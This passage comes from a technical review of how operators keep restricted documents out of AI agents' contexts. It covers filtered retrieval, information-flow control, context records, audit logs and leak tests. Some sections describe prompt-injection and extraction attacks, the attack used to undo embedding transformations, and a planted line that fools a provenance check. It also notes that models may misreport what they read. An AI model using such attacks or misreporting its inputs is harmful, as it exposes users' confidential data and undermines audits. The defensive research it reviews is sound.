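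Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that accept the filter as part of the search, and claim that these have perfect recall at any size. That is true of exact search, but an approximate index can still miss permitted passages under a filter. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, recommend separate partitions for roles with narrow access and a shared index with a filter for roles that can read most of the store.

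Arceo and Narsing's guarantee holds only if the login service connects each user to the right customer, nobody alters a document's ownership mark after it enters the store, and the database applies the filter it receives. An operator can test the last condition by sending searches directly to the database and comparing the results with the ownership marks.

### Labels that follow the data

A filter on the store cannot control what the agent does with a passage after reading it. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data and carrying the labels through every later step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to agents in a system called FIDES. FIDES finds the permitted readers of a whole context, *S*, by intersecting the reader lists of everything in it, as Liu does for a merged note.

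Everything the model writes from that context gets the label *S*. Before the agent sends text through a channel whose recipients are *R*, the program checks that *R* ⊆ *S*. If Dana's agent has read passage B, which only the personnel department may see, *S* contains nobody outside that department. The agent can email Dana's colleagues in personnel, but the program blocks any email to Bob, even one about lunch, because it cannot tell which parts of the context shaped the model's words.

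One confidential document could therefore block most of the agent's later work. FIDES reduces this problem by storing such results under variable names and showing the main model only the names. The model can then have the content sent to Dana without reading it. If the task depends on the document's content, a second model with no tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so the operator may decide that it can safely be shared more widely than the document.

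In AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with attacks built in, FIDES stopped every attack that used planted instructions, provided the policies were appropriate. With OpenAI's GPT-4o model, it also completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under enforced policies. Without policy checks, it let attacks through like the other designs, because the labels don't block anything by themselves.

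This differs from the operator's promise, because FIDES normally checks what leaves through a tool and treats calls to the model and answers to the user as harmless. Passage B could enter a context in a session where Bob sees the reply, without the check on outgoing email ever running. Costa and colleagues note that the program can also check policies earlier, as soon as the agent proposes an action. An operator could use that to treat every model call as a channel whose recipients are the current viewers. The program would then refuse to send the model any context that one of those viewers is not allowed to read, much as Liu's rule does. The second model needs the same check, because a passage that only it reads has still entered a context.

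Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers the direct movement of data but not what someone can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent looks up removal firms after reading the board's plan, a coworker who can see its tool calls may guess what the plan says. To prevent that, the program would have to forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive to be useful, and they are probably right for most office work.

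Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, let the operator write more varied rules. Their system, FORGE, records an agent's messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which. Before each action, a separate program tests the graph against rules in Datalog, a language from database research. One of their rules is:

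`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

One rule in FORGE blocks an action that sends data outside if both untrusted text and secret data could have influenced the action. Two other rules pass the "tainted" and "secret" marks from each event to the events that depend on it, through any number of steps. On AgentDojo, FORGE was about as secure as information-flow control and completed substantially more tasks.

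Palumbo and colleagues say the surrounding software must stop every action for inspection before it takes effect and must supply the rules with true facts. A missing fact can cause a leak, because Datalog treats any fact it can't find or derive as false. If nobody has marked the board's plan as secret, `HasSecret` is false and the rule above lets the plan out. A rule that denies access unless it finds a permission is safer, since a missing fact then blocks the action. An auditor should therefore check whether each rule allows or blocks an action when a fact is missing.

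Actions in FORGE are usually emails and web requests. To keep forbidden documents out of the context, the operator must also treat reading a document as an action and write a rule for it. FORGE can compile a policy from ordinary language into Datalog, but the guarantee covers only the compiled rules. If the translation drops an exception for files under investigation, FORGE will enforce the policy without that exception.

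### Privacy Conductor

*Privacy Conductor* places a gate between the model and the documents, and tests what happens when a model writes the labels the gate uses. The gate takes six inputs: the requester's role, the setting in which the role applies, the people the requester is responsible for, and the document's permitted roles, sensitivity and subject. It refuses access unless every condition is met. For example, a doctor can open a patient's record only if doctors may read that kind of record and the patient is assigned to that doctor. Rephrasing a request can't change the decision, because the wording is not an input.

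The researchers invented a clinic with 24 people and 105 documents and ran all 2,520 pairs of person and document through the gate. It permitted 259 and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required. Because the test covered every pair, sampling could not have hidden an error among them. The test shows that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules or the labels are good.

The researchers then had six language models, one of them in two settings, write the labels in place of a person. The models chose the right sensitivity for 78 to 86 per cent of the documents. They did much worse at listing the roles permitted to read each document, getting the exact list right for 23 to 80 per cent. With these labels, the same correct gate released 9 to 64 combinations that the original policy refused, and refused 26 to 100 that the policy allowed.

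The models were also inconsistent, with between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions changing when the researchers repeated the labelling five times with identical requests. Taking a majority vote of the five hardly helped, and for one model it produced more wrongful releases than any single attempt. The paper's explanation is convincing. A document's text shows that it concerns a patient's diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether this clinic lets its billing staff read diagnoses, which is a decision somebody has to make.

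One person wrote the reference labels, so some of the models' apparent errors may be cases where two experts would disagree. This doesn't affect the five repetitions, which compare each model only with itself. In a separate test without the gate, the models judged 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The most accurate model agreed with the courts on 87.8 per cent of them, but it allowed 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures.

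In the design, a search first finds candidate documents by their embeddings, and the gate then checks whether the person may see each one. The experiments fed pairs of people and documents directly to the gate, so they did not test the search. If the search returns only a fixed number of candidates, forbidden documents can still displace permitted ones. The researchers also assumed that everyone acts in good faith. An operator who adopts the design would need to test the search, the login system and the list of who is responsible for whom.

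### Access rules built into the embeddings

The last approach uses a secret transformation for each policy instead of a separate filter. The system applies the transformation to the policy's vectors before storing them. When a user asks a question, a trusted server applies the same transformation to the question. Passages under the same policy still match the question, while the others end up far from it. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) examines how much security this gives.

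One version adds an "anchor" to each vector, a block of extra numbers that is the same for every passage under a policy. Vectors and anchors have length 1 at first, anchors of different policies are at right angles, and the system multiplies each anchor by a number *M*. Between a request and a passage under the same policy, the cosine similarity is

(*c* + *M*²) / (1 + *M*²),

where *c* is their original similarity. Under different policies, the *M*² in the numerator disappears, and the rest is at most 1. Since *c* is never below −1, every permitted passage ranks above every forbidden one if *M*² − 1 > 1, that is, if *M*² > 2. With *M* = 2, permitted passages score at least 0.6 and forbidden ones at most 0.2.

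In a test with nine policies and 400 documents under each, an ordinary search returned at least one forbidden document for every question, and about 86 per cent of all its results were forbidden. With the transformations, the search returned no forbidden documents and found as many of the right ones as a search that removed forbidden documents first.

However, the formula only ranks permitted passages above forbidden ones; it does not exclude the forbidden ones. If a policy covers only four passages and the search returns ten, the other six will be forbidden passages unless the system also sets a minimum score. The test could not reveal this because every policy covered far more than ten documents. The value of *M* also matters. When the researchers used cosine similarity with a very large value designed for another measure of distance, forbidden documents stayed out, but Recall@10 fell to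 0.02 because the scores were too close together for the computer to tell them apart.

Nouyep and colleagues then tested whether the transformations keep the vectors themselves secret by giving an attacker some original vectors with their transformed versions. With 200 to 400 of these pairs, the attacker could undo the transformation well enough that a search returned at least eight of the same top ten results. To forge a request under someone else's policy, the attacker needed 200 to 300 pairs against the weakest design and up to 1,800 against the strongest. Without any pairs or keys, the company hosting the database could sort the stored vectors by policy almost perfectly. This would not let it read the board's papers, but it could see when the board's collection suddenly grew.

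The first two attacks are difficult because the attacker must obtain pairs from the target policy, for example by colluding with the hosting company. To forge a request, the attacker must also send it to the database without going through the trusted server. The researchers present these attacks as a measure of the protection that remains after such a breach, and they know of no commercial product that uses the implementations they tested. They suggest that a trusted server authenticate each transformed request before it reaches the database, which would restore the kind of separate check these designs try to avoid.

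## What must be recorded, and how is the record checked against the policy?

Every design for keeping passage A out of Bob's context relies on parts that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a login service that mistakes him for someone else. To find such a failure afterwards, an auditor has to know what the model received in a particular call. The program has to record the context when it makes the call, because the documents, permissions and software may all have changed by the time the auditor asks the same question again.

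Researchers have paid little attention to such records. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and counted only 88 on reconstructing which stored items led to an action, and they judged this work shallow. They point out that if the program didn't record where an item came from, an auditor can inspect only what the memory holds now and has to guess which entry caused a past answer.

### Chat logs, citations and product logs

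A chat log holds Bob's question and the agent's reply. It leaves out the instructions, search results, memory entries and tool results, where exposures occur.

Citations leave out whatever the model received but did not cite. They can also make the model's access look broader than it was, since a citation usually names a whole file even if only one harmless passage entered the context.

The logs that software companies provide for compliance departments contain more. According to Microsoft, its audit record for a Copilot interaction includes the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed. For each resource, the record can give an identifier, the sensitivity label, what Copilot did with it, and any policy that blocked access. An administrator could learn from this that Copilot opened a Highly Confidential file for Bob. But the record doesn't include the file's version, the passages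 that entered the context, or who had the right to read the file at the time. It also identifies the prompt and the reply only by number. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, Microsoft says the audit log holds an identifier for the conversation but not its text. A separate product tries to retrieve the text.

### What a context record contains

A context record is a stored account of exactly what one model call received and where each part came from. Suppose that at 3 p.m. on 3 March, Bob asks about the office closure. The system now filters before ranking, using labels that it copied into the index at midnight. The search returns passages C, D and E, and the program adds entry M from the company's shared memory.

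| Field | Entry for Bob's call | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The exact text sent to the model, or its hash | Shows whether the list of items is complete |
| Items | C, D, E and M, each with a version number | Identifies what to look up |
| Labels | The label that the filter used for each item | Shows why the filter admitted it |
| Sources | Vector search for C, D and E; shared memory for M | Shows how each item got in |
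| Viewers | Bob, as identified by his login | Determines whose rights apply |
| Policy | The version of the rules in force | Allows a fair check after the rules change |
| Time | 3 March, 3 p.m., to the second | Determines which permissions applied |
| Omissions | F, because it ranked fourth | Helps to find wrongly excluded items |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a text. Changing a single comma in the text gives a different hash, and with a modern method nobody can find two texts with the same hash. An auditor can fetch the recorded versions of the items, put them into the recorded template in the recorded order, and compute the hash of the result. If it matches the recorded hash, the input contained nothing that the record left out. If a developer has added Bob's calendar to every prompt without listing it as an item, the hashes will differ. The mismatch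 doesn't show what the extra text was, so finding the cause may require the full input.

The list of omissions can't include everything the agent didn't receive, which could be a million passages. A practical record lists the candidates the program dropped and the filter the search applied. Since this system filters first, A and B were never candidates, and the record contains only the filter that kept them out.

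*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a research system that makes such a list for every model call. Its "context manifest" marks each stored item as included or omitted and gives a reason, such as a missing permission or a lack of space. An auditor can then tell a passage withheld under the policy from one that didn't fit. The manifest also shows whether the program used an item word for word, shortened it or cut it off. It holds hashes, labels and token counts, but none of the items' text.

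Zhang warns that complete evidence does not mean an action was safe. In a scripted test of 33 tasks, every action the system performed had a matching audit record. This result covers actions such as changing a file and does not show whether the manifests matched what the model received.

### Tracing text back to its source

Bob's context record shows that M came from shared memory with the label "all staff". It doesn't show that Dana's agent wrote M as a summary of passages A and B, or that the memory gave M that label by default. To find that out, an auditor needs a record made when Dana's agent wrote M.

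*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that the harness, the code that runs between model calls, write a record whenever text moves between an agent's stores. The records cover eight kinds of transfer, including assembling a context, compacting a conversation, writing or merging memories, and handing work to another agent. Each record lists the identifiers, hashes and labels of what went in and what came out. When Dana's agent saved its summary, the record would have listed A and B as inputs and M as the output, and an auditor could have traced Bob's copy back to the board's plan.

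The harness must identify a text's source from its own list of tool calls, not from the text itself. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one planted line with a false source defeated a simple check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

The records also form a hash chain. If *r*ₙ is the content of record *n* and *H* the hash function, the record's hash is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

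If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. But an operator who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the hash chain alone can't prove to outsiders that the log is unaltered. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the operator is honest and that nobody has tampered with the harness.

The researchers tested their records on 240 staged runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault, such as a lost instruction or an approval that the agent used twice. Checks on the full records caught 98.3 per cent of the faults, compared with 23.3 per cent for a common tracing format and 16.7 per cent for a log of tool calls. The tracing format also raised false alarms on 35 per cent of the faultless runs, while the other two raised none. Removing the links between inputs and outputs from the full records reduced the share of faults that could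 be traced to the right step from 98.3 to 48.3 per cent.

The large gap partly reflects the choice of faults. Many of them occurred in transfers that ordinary logs don't cover, and none was a search that returned a forbidden document. The overhead of recording is clearer. Records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers needs about half a megabyte. For most kinds of transfer, writing the record typically took 12 to 22 millionths of a second.

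### Auditing Bob's call

On 1 April, an auditor examines the call. She takes the four items from the record and looks up who was allowed to read them at 3 p.m. on 3 March. She checks this in the systems that store the documents, not in the search index.

At 11 a.m. on 3 March, the owner of passage E, which is about the canteen contract, had restricted it to the facilities department. The index still had E's label from midnight. The owner opened E to all staff again a week later, and Bob has since moved to another team.

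| Item | Label that the filter used | Readers at the time of the call | Readers on 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | All staff | All staff | All staff |
| D | Bob's team | Bob's team, including Bob | Bob's team, without Bob |
| E | All staff | Facilities department | All staff |
| M | All staff | Board members who work in personnel | Board members who work in personnel |

M has no owner who set its readers, so the auditor follows the transfer record to A and B and intersects their reader lists. She then recomputes the admissible set. Of the six passages and M, Bob was entitled to C, D and F. Writing Ctx for the recorded items and Adm for her own result, she gets

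Ctx \ Adm = {C, D, E, M} \ {C, D, F} = {E, M}.

The backslash means "without", so E and M are the exposures. She also checks for wrongly excluded items. The three best admissible passages were C, D and F, but F is missing from the context because E took its place.

If the auditor had relied on the labels in the record, she would have passed all four items. The filter admitted E because it was labelled "all staff", and the record holds the same outdated label. Checking only the record's labels can reveal a filter that ignored them, but not a label that was out of date. If she had used the permissions in force on 1 April, she would also have passed E, and she would have wrongly flagged D.

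She therefore needs the history of each document's permissions and each group's membership. Some systems show only the current state. An operator can save a copy of the permissions every night, but two nightly copies would show only that E's readers changed at some point on 3 March. The auditor couldn't tell whether the change came before Bob's question, so she should mark E as undecided. She should do the same if the change and the call were recorded a second apart, because two systems' clocks rarely agree exactly.

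The auditor's program should share no code with the filter. If a programmer reversed a comparison in the filter and the auditor reused that function, both programs would make the same mistake and the audit would find no differences. It is safer if someone other than the filter's programmer writes the audit program, working from the written policy. When the two programs disagree, the filter may be wrong, the audit program may contain an error, or the policy may allow two readings, so someone has to settle each case by hand.

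The record's list of viewers also needs an outside check, because any errors in the login service carry over into it. The auditor can compare the list with the login history and, for a shared chat, with the channel's membership at the time. If a rule limits the purposes data can be used for, a person still has to judge whether the task fits them.

Once the auditor knows what went wrong, she can look for other cases. Any context record that contains E and was made between 11 a.m. and the next copy of the labels may be another exposure, depending on who the viewers were. She can also use the records to list every call that received M.

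### When the record leaves something out

The recomputation checks only the items in the record. If a programming error had left M off the list, the auditor would have found E and missed M. The hash check would reveal the omission if the program computed the hash from the text it actually sent. The auditor can also find missing items by comparing the context record with the stores' own logs.

Let *L* be the items that left the stores for Bob's call, according to the stores' logs, and *R* the items listed in the context record, whether marked as included or omitted. An item in *L* \ *R* left a store but isn't in the record. It may have reached the model unrecorded, or the program may have discarded it without recording the omission. An item in *R* \ *L* is in the record, but no store logged its release. It may have come from a cache, or the store's log may be incomplete.

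The comparison has to use the log of the store that the agent read from. Indexing a document copies its text, so the document system logs a read when the indexing program makes the copy in January, but not when Bob's agent searches the index in March. For search results, the auditor needs the index's log. The document system's log is useful for files that the agent opens directly. Including the model call's identifier in every request to a store also helps. Otherwise the auditor has to match entries by account and time, which is unreliable when many agents share one account.

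A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows why the log itself needs checking. Until a fix in August 2025, Copilot could under certain conditions read a file and use its content without a matching entry in the audit log. According to heise's *AI assistant*, Zack Korman, technology chief of a software start-up, noticed the gap in early July 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had already told a security conference in August 2024 about errors in how file accesses were logged. Customers' logs may therefore have been incomplete for months.

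The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to 17 August. It says Microsoft reportedly rated the flaw "important" but did not notify customers or give it a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track flaws. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* also classes the case as an incident, though it describes no specific harm.

Because of the gap, customers couldn't use the log to rule out that Copilot had let someone read a file they had no right to open, though the gap doesn't show that this happened. An auditor could have recomputed the permissions for every file in the log, found no violations, and still missed one involving an unlogged file. A log that the file store wrote independently would have revealed the missing entries.

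Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test in which the audit record listed the files Copilot had reviewed after the fix was in place. The compliance records that Microsoft keeps in the user's mailbox also held a list of files. An administrator can compare the two lists, but a match is good evidence only if different code produced each one.

### Which component should write the log?

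The Copilot case suggests that the component that releases the data should also write the log entry, in the same operation. The index should log a passage when it returns it. The program that calls the model should make the context record from the exact text it is about to send, not from a list that another component prepared earlier. A component that formats replies and citations is a poor choice for logging, because what the answer mentions may differ from what the model received.

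The model shouldn't write any of the log. Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write it because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They also keep the log in a store that the agent can't change.

Software that records an agent's actions from outside the model can still miss some of them. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system for reviewing the work of coding agents. It uses hooks, which are points at which the agent's software notifies another program of an event. Because hooks may miss some ways of using tools, the system also copies the full session transcript and treats that as the authoritative version. When it doesn't recognise an entry, it notes the gap instead of dropping the entry. It also separates the captured records from the links that a language model adds to explain them, so a reviewer can tell evidence from interpretation.

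Agent libOS records each planned action before it contacts an outside service. If the system crashes before it receives the result, it marks the outcome as unknown rather than assuming that nothing happened. An operator can apply the same rule to context records by saving each record before calling the model, and making no call if the save fails. The agent then stops working whenever logging fails. An operator who can't accept these interruptions has to exclude unrecorded calls from any claim about what the agent saw.

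### Finding the evidence in a large record

A company's agents may make thousands of calls a day, so an auditor must also be able to find the relevant records. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the organisation of a record matters. Its system, QuantHarness, uses a language model to turn written requests into trading strategies and saves the files and decisions from every stage.

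The researchers had a language model act as an auditor and asked it for the exact location and hash of particular pieces of evidence. It worked with 44 run records from 30 tasks. Each record came in three versions, and the auditor could make the same number of lookups in each. Separately, the researchers tried to replay each run's final decision by repeating the tests and working out whether the system should have accepted the strategy.

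| Version of the record | Requested evidence recovered | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with links between them | 100.0% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without this organisation | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The auditor found less than half the evidence in the unorganised version, although it contained the same files. This supports linking each item in a context record directly to its version, its label, the policy and the transfer that created it. A folder of prompts may hold the same information, but few auditors will have time to piece it together.

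The percentages may not apply to checks of data access. The tasks were rule-based strategies for Chinese shares, and one model generated all of them. The evidence was about how a strategy was developed, not whether anyone was permitted to read a document. The researchers also designed the organised format themselves. A human auditor or more lookups might have narrowed the gap.

### Content on the provider's side

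An operator's program can record only what it sends and what comes back. If another company runs the model, the model may receive something different from what the program sent. With OpenAI's hosted file search, for example, passage A could enter Bob's context on OpenAI's servers without appearing in the operator's record, unless the developer requested the search results.

A provider could also add its own instructions or summarise a long conversation to make it fit. The operator's record would then list forty messages when the model had received a one-page summary. If Bob then joined Dana's conversation, the operator would need to replace that summary but might not know it exists.

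Text can influence a model even after the program has removed it from the request. To save time, a server may keep a KV cache, which holds the results of calculations on text that the model has already processed. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026), cited by Shah and Kathrotia, tested what happens when an agent abandons a line of work but the server keeps this cache. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover cache changed a decision that it should not have affected. A record of the request would not have shown the problem, because the request no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache solved the problem every time.

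The test used models that anyone can run on their own servers. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly when a server keeps its state between turns, and less when it reuses a cache only for exactly matching text. They advise the operator to note in the record if a provider hides its cache. After undoing a step, the program should resend the whole prompt without relying on anything stored on the server.

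Token counts offer a rough check on whether the provider added text to a request. If the operator counts 3,000 tokens in its request and the provider reports an input of 4,500, something added the other 1,500. Some of those may be harmless formatting, but the count doesn't show what they contain. A provider may also leave its own additions out of the total, so matching counts don't prove that nothing was added. Where the operator can't find out what the provider added, it should record "unknown" rather than leave the field empty, and limit its claim to the text that its own program sent.

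### The privacy cost of keeping contexts

A full context record contains everything that any agent received for any user. Dana's record includes the board's plan, and another may include an employee's medical note. If the company keeps all of these in one log, an engineer fixing the search could read documents that the search would never show her. The log therefore needs access rules at least as strict as those for the documents. Entries for withheld documents also need protection, because a title alone can reveal confidential information.

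The recomputation audit needs very little text. The auditor found both exposures in Bob's call from identifiers, versions, times and permissions. She would need the text to investigate a hash that doesn't match, or to discover that someone had pasted the board's figures into a page open to all staff. An operator can therefore keep the identifiers much longer than the full text. Agent libOS can optionally reduce stored content from the full text to a summary and then to a hash, while keeping the links between records.

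An ordinary hash doesn't always hide the text. If the log contains the hash of "Carla's salary is £60,000", anyone who knows the form of the sentence can try every salary from £20,000 to £200,000 until the hash matches, which takes a computer less than a second. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key, for fixed identifiers, and encrypted or restricted storage for any full text that an auditor may need. Keyed hashes also make sense for short texts like Carla's salary.

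Another approach gives the auditor less to read. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a safety audit that uses a compressed context of the user's task, the proposed action and selected evidence. The context keeps the source of each piece of history, because an email address means something different in a tool's output than in a user's instruction. The paper acknowledges that a short excerpt can omit a restriction. That compromise may be reasonable for judging a single action, but it doesn't suit an audit of data access, because the excerpt could leave out the one item the agent wasn't allowed to see.

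Detailed records also have legal consequences. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a record of the files Copilot opened for a user could lead the other side in a lawsuit to demand those files. This could include files that Copilot opened only briefly while searching.

If the company deletes its transfer records after 90 days but keeps M in memory for two years, nobody will be able to trace M back to A and B. Shah and Kathrotia therefore require the operator to keep any conversation that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists. This can conflict with a promise to delete conversations, in which case the operator may have to delete the memory too.

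If the board deletes passage A, the operator must also remove its text from the log, because the log's full copy of Dana's old context still contains it. The operator can keep A's identifier, permission history and keyed hash. An auditor could then still establish that Bob's agent received a summary of A, but could no longer read A.

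## How can the claim be tested, and what do zero violations show?

Context records cover only the questions people happened to ask. If nobody on Bob's team has asked about redundancy pay, a month of clean records doesn't show what Bob's agent would receive if he asked. A tester can ask such questions deliberately, using test accounts and documents, and compare the resulting context with the policy. Many published tests check the agent's reply instead, because that requires no access to the system's internals.

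### Why answers are weak evidence

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measured how much replies depend on the model that writes them. They ran six published attacks that ask questions and tell the model to repeat the passages it received. On a collection of company emails, one attack retrieved 87.4 per cent of the maximum number of different passages when the model was Gemini 3 Flash, and 83.3 per cent when it was o4-mini. But Gemini 3 Flash repeated much of a retrieved passage in 88.5 per cent of its replies, and o4-mini in only 31.7 per cent. Someone who read only the replies would have judged the system with o4-mini much safer, although its search retrieved almost as much.

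In Liu's main experiment, most contexts from the unfiltered search contained forbidden items, yet only seven of nearly 10,000 answers gave a fact about the wrong person. The graders looked only for that kind of error, so they may have missed other leaks.

A test that asks only one question is even weaker. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that redacts short runs of text copied from protected documents. It stopped all long verbatim copying, but with the model Qwen3-8B, one question still recovered 3.3 per cent of the hidden facts. An attacker who adapted each question to the previous reply recovered 48.3 per cent by the third question.

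An agent's replies can also reveal less while its context contains as much disallowed data as before. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a method that made withdrawn information harder to recover from an agent's answers. The agent's tool results still contained the information, and the overall recovery rate did not change.

Asking the agent "Which documents can you see?" is also an unreliable test. The model has access only to the text in the current call, so its answer can't cover documents that another question would retrieve. It may also omit items, invent some, or follow an instruction not to mention them.

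A program-generated notice is more useful, but only for the item it concerns. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, reports that when a data loss prevention rule stops Copilot from opening a file it needs, users see a message that some relevant content was left out because of the organisation's policy. The message shows that the rule worked for that file. If a fault keeps the rule from working, as happened with labelled emails in early 2026, Copilot isn't blocked and no message appears.

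### Planted documents

A planted document is a harmless document with a unique marker, placed where a given viewer must not reach it. Suppose a tester puts a memo in the board's folder saying that the Leeds archive will move to Tamsin Quay, a place she has made up. She waits until the memo is indexed, then uses an account with Bob's rights to ask the agent where the archive is going. If "Tamsin Quay" appears anywhere in the agent's context, forbidden text has entered it.

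The marker must not occur anywhere else. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes a defence that inserts meaningless strings into retrieved passages and checks the replies for them. The defence raises no alarm if the model reads a passage but doesn't repeat the string. A meaningless string also tends to disappear when a model summarises a document. An invented fact is more likely to survive, so the tester can look for it in memory entries too.

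The tester must ask a question for which the search would normally retrieve the memo. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a paper on auditing whether a provider trains models on users' private documents, auditors upload realistic documents to their own accounts, write matching queries, and confirm that the search found the document. The tester can confirm this by repeating the question from an account that is allowed to read the memo. If the search doesn't retrieve the memo there either, its absence from Bob's context is not evidence that the filter works.

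She can also switch the filter off in a test copy. When Arceo and Narsing did this, nearly every question returned another customer's documents, so finding zero violations with the filter on was evidence that the filter worked.

In the opinion article *Enforce AI at the Intelligence Layer*, Dzhingarov (2026) recommends automatically testing whether an unauthorised test user can retrieve planted fake secrets, and stopping a software release if even one is retrieved. This is sensible and takes little effort. But an operator can also get zero violations by planting very few documents or by asking questions that don't match them.

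A new memo has the right label because the tester has just created it, so testing with it doesn't show whether the agent can see an old board paper that lost its label during a file conversion. She can cover more cases by sending planted facts through the routes that real documents take. For example, she can attach one to an email, put one in a database field, and have Dana's agent summarise one into shared memory. Each planted fact tests only its own route and folder.

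### The same request from two viewers

In an example from Klisura and colleagues, a system answers a clinician's query but refuses the same query from an office clerk. The same comparison works for contexts. Dana may read passages A, B, C, E and F about the office closure, and Bob may read C, D, E and F. If the system filters before ranking and keeps the top three passages, the same question should give Dana A, B and C, and Bob C, D and E. If both receive A, B and C, the system may not be filtering by viewer, or the program may be using one account for everybody.

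The tester should send Dana's request first and Bob's immediately afterwards, because a cache might give Bob the result it saved for Dana. The tester should then repeat the test with a new question, sending Bob's request first. Bob's saved result contains only what he may read, but if the cache gives it to Dana, she could miss passages A and B.

The tester has to compare each viewer's context with the written policy as well as with the other viewers' contexts, because comparing viewers only with each other would miss a document that they all receive but none may read. Test accounts are also simpler than real ones. An employee of fifteen years may still have access rights from three earlier jobs, which a new test account would lack.

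*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a study of a commercial property-management database, tests the claim in stages. It checks whether the rules hold for invented inputs, whether they hold for production data, and whether the running server limits a real user to the customers that the user's credential covers. Three of its access checks failed only because the system refused the request with an unexpected error code, so none of the three exposed data.

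### Removing the forbidden items

To test noninterference, the tester makes two copies of the store. In one copy, she deletes everything Bob is not allowed to read. She sends the same requests to both under Bob's account and compares the contexts, which should be identical. Some approximate indexes are built with random steps, so she first compares two complete copies to see how much their results vary without any deletion.

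Liu ran a similar comparison by adding up to eight competing facts about other people to each conversation history. In all 10,000 histories, each guarded memory fetched the same 20 candidates and assembled the same context however many facts Liu added. The unfiltered search did not do this in any history. Liu built the word index only once for each history, so the comparison may not show whether forbidden text changes word weights.

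This test finds a fault that testing with planted documents misses. If a system filters passages after ranking them, Bob never receives the planted memo, but his context changes when the forbidden passages are deleted.

The test can miss forbidden text that the tester doesn't know about. Suppose the tester deletes documents A and B but leaves M, the summary of them that Dana's agent saved in shared memory. M enters Bob's context from both copies, so the contexts match and the test passes. To catch M, the tester would have to regenerate the summaries in each copy after deleting the documents.

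### Revocation with timed retries

To measure how long a revocation takes to work, the tester first asks a question and confirms that the document reaches the test account's context. She then withdraws access and repeats the question at fixed intervals. If she asks once a minute, she can measure the delay only to within a minute.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports such a measurement for agents' actions. The program that approved actions checked a revocation service for changes every five seconds. After a revocation, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2 seconds, to reject all requests. These delays are about what we would expect from a five-second interval, since a change at a random moment waits half an interval on average. By the same reasoning, an index that copies its labels every midnight would be out of date for an average of 12 hours after each change.

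*5W1H+Which* (2026) counts a late result as a violation only if it comes after the declared deadline for a change in access to take effect. An operator who never declares a deadline can therefore explain away any delay. The evidence must also show that the person, the resource and the policy version were the same, and that no exception still allowed access.

The tester should score requests made before and after access is revoked separately, because refusing a permitted request is a different mistake from admitting a forbidden one. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) does this for web applications. Its method raised no false alarms on legitimate requests before the revocation and blocked every request made after it.

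Passing a test with one kind of change is weak evidence that a system handles other kinds. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a program for running tools that passes every test in which someone cancels a permission, but fails every test in which the action's target has changed since the approval. Similarly, a system might enforce Bob's removal from a reader list at once, yet in another test let him use an old approval for passage C to read restricted figures that the passage's owner has since added.

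*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a guard for agent memories that withholds revoked records, as well as older records that contradict newer ones. If the guard can't determine which of two conflicting records is older, it withholds neither. It also stops withholding outdated records once it has withheld a set share of the results. A test with one clearly dated record would not trigger either exception, so the tester should replace several records at once and leave the dates off some of them.

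### Differential tests and deliberate faults

A differential test gives the same inputs to two programs and looks for disagreements. Liu generated small random sets of people, items, audiences and permissions. A reference version of the admission rule computed what each context should admit. Liu compared the results with what happened on every path through the memory systems, including searches and direct lookups. All 94 cases passed.

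*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the same method for Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. The developers wrote a readable model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and compared it with the production code on random inputs. They found subtle bugs before release through both the proofs and the comparisons. They also made sure to generate a balanced mix of inputs, without which such a test can reveal very little. If a typical user is allowed to read 1 per cent of the documents, a faulty program that refuses everything would still agree with a correct one on 99 per cent of random pairs of user and document.

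Two programs can also contain the same error. Liu's two memories share policy code, so comparing them can't reveal an error in that code. Two programmers can misread an ambiguous policy in the same way. And comparing two versions of the check won't reveal a route to the context that never calls the check.

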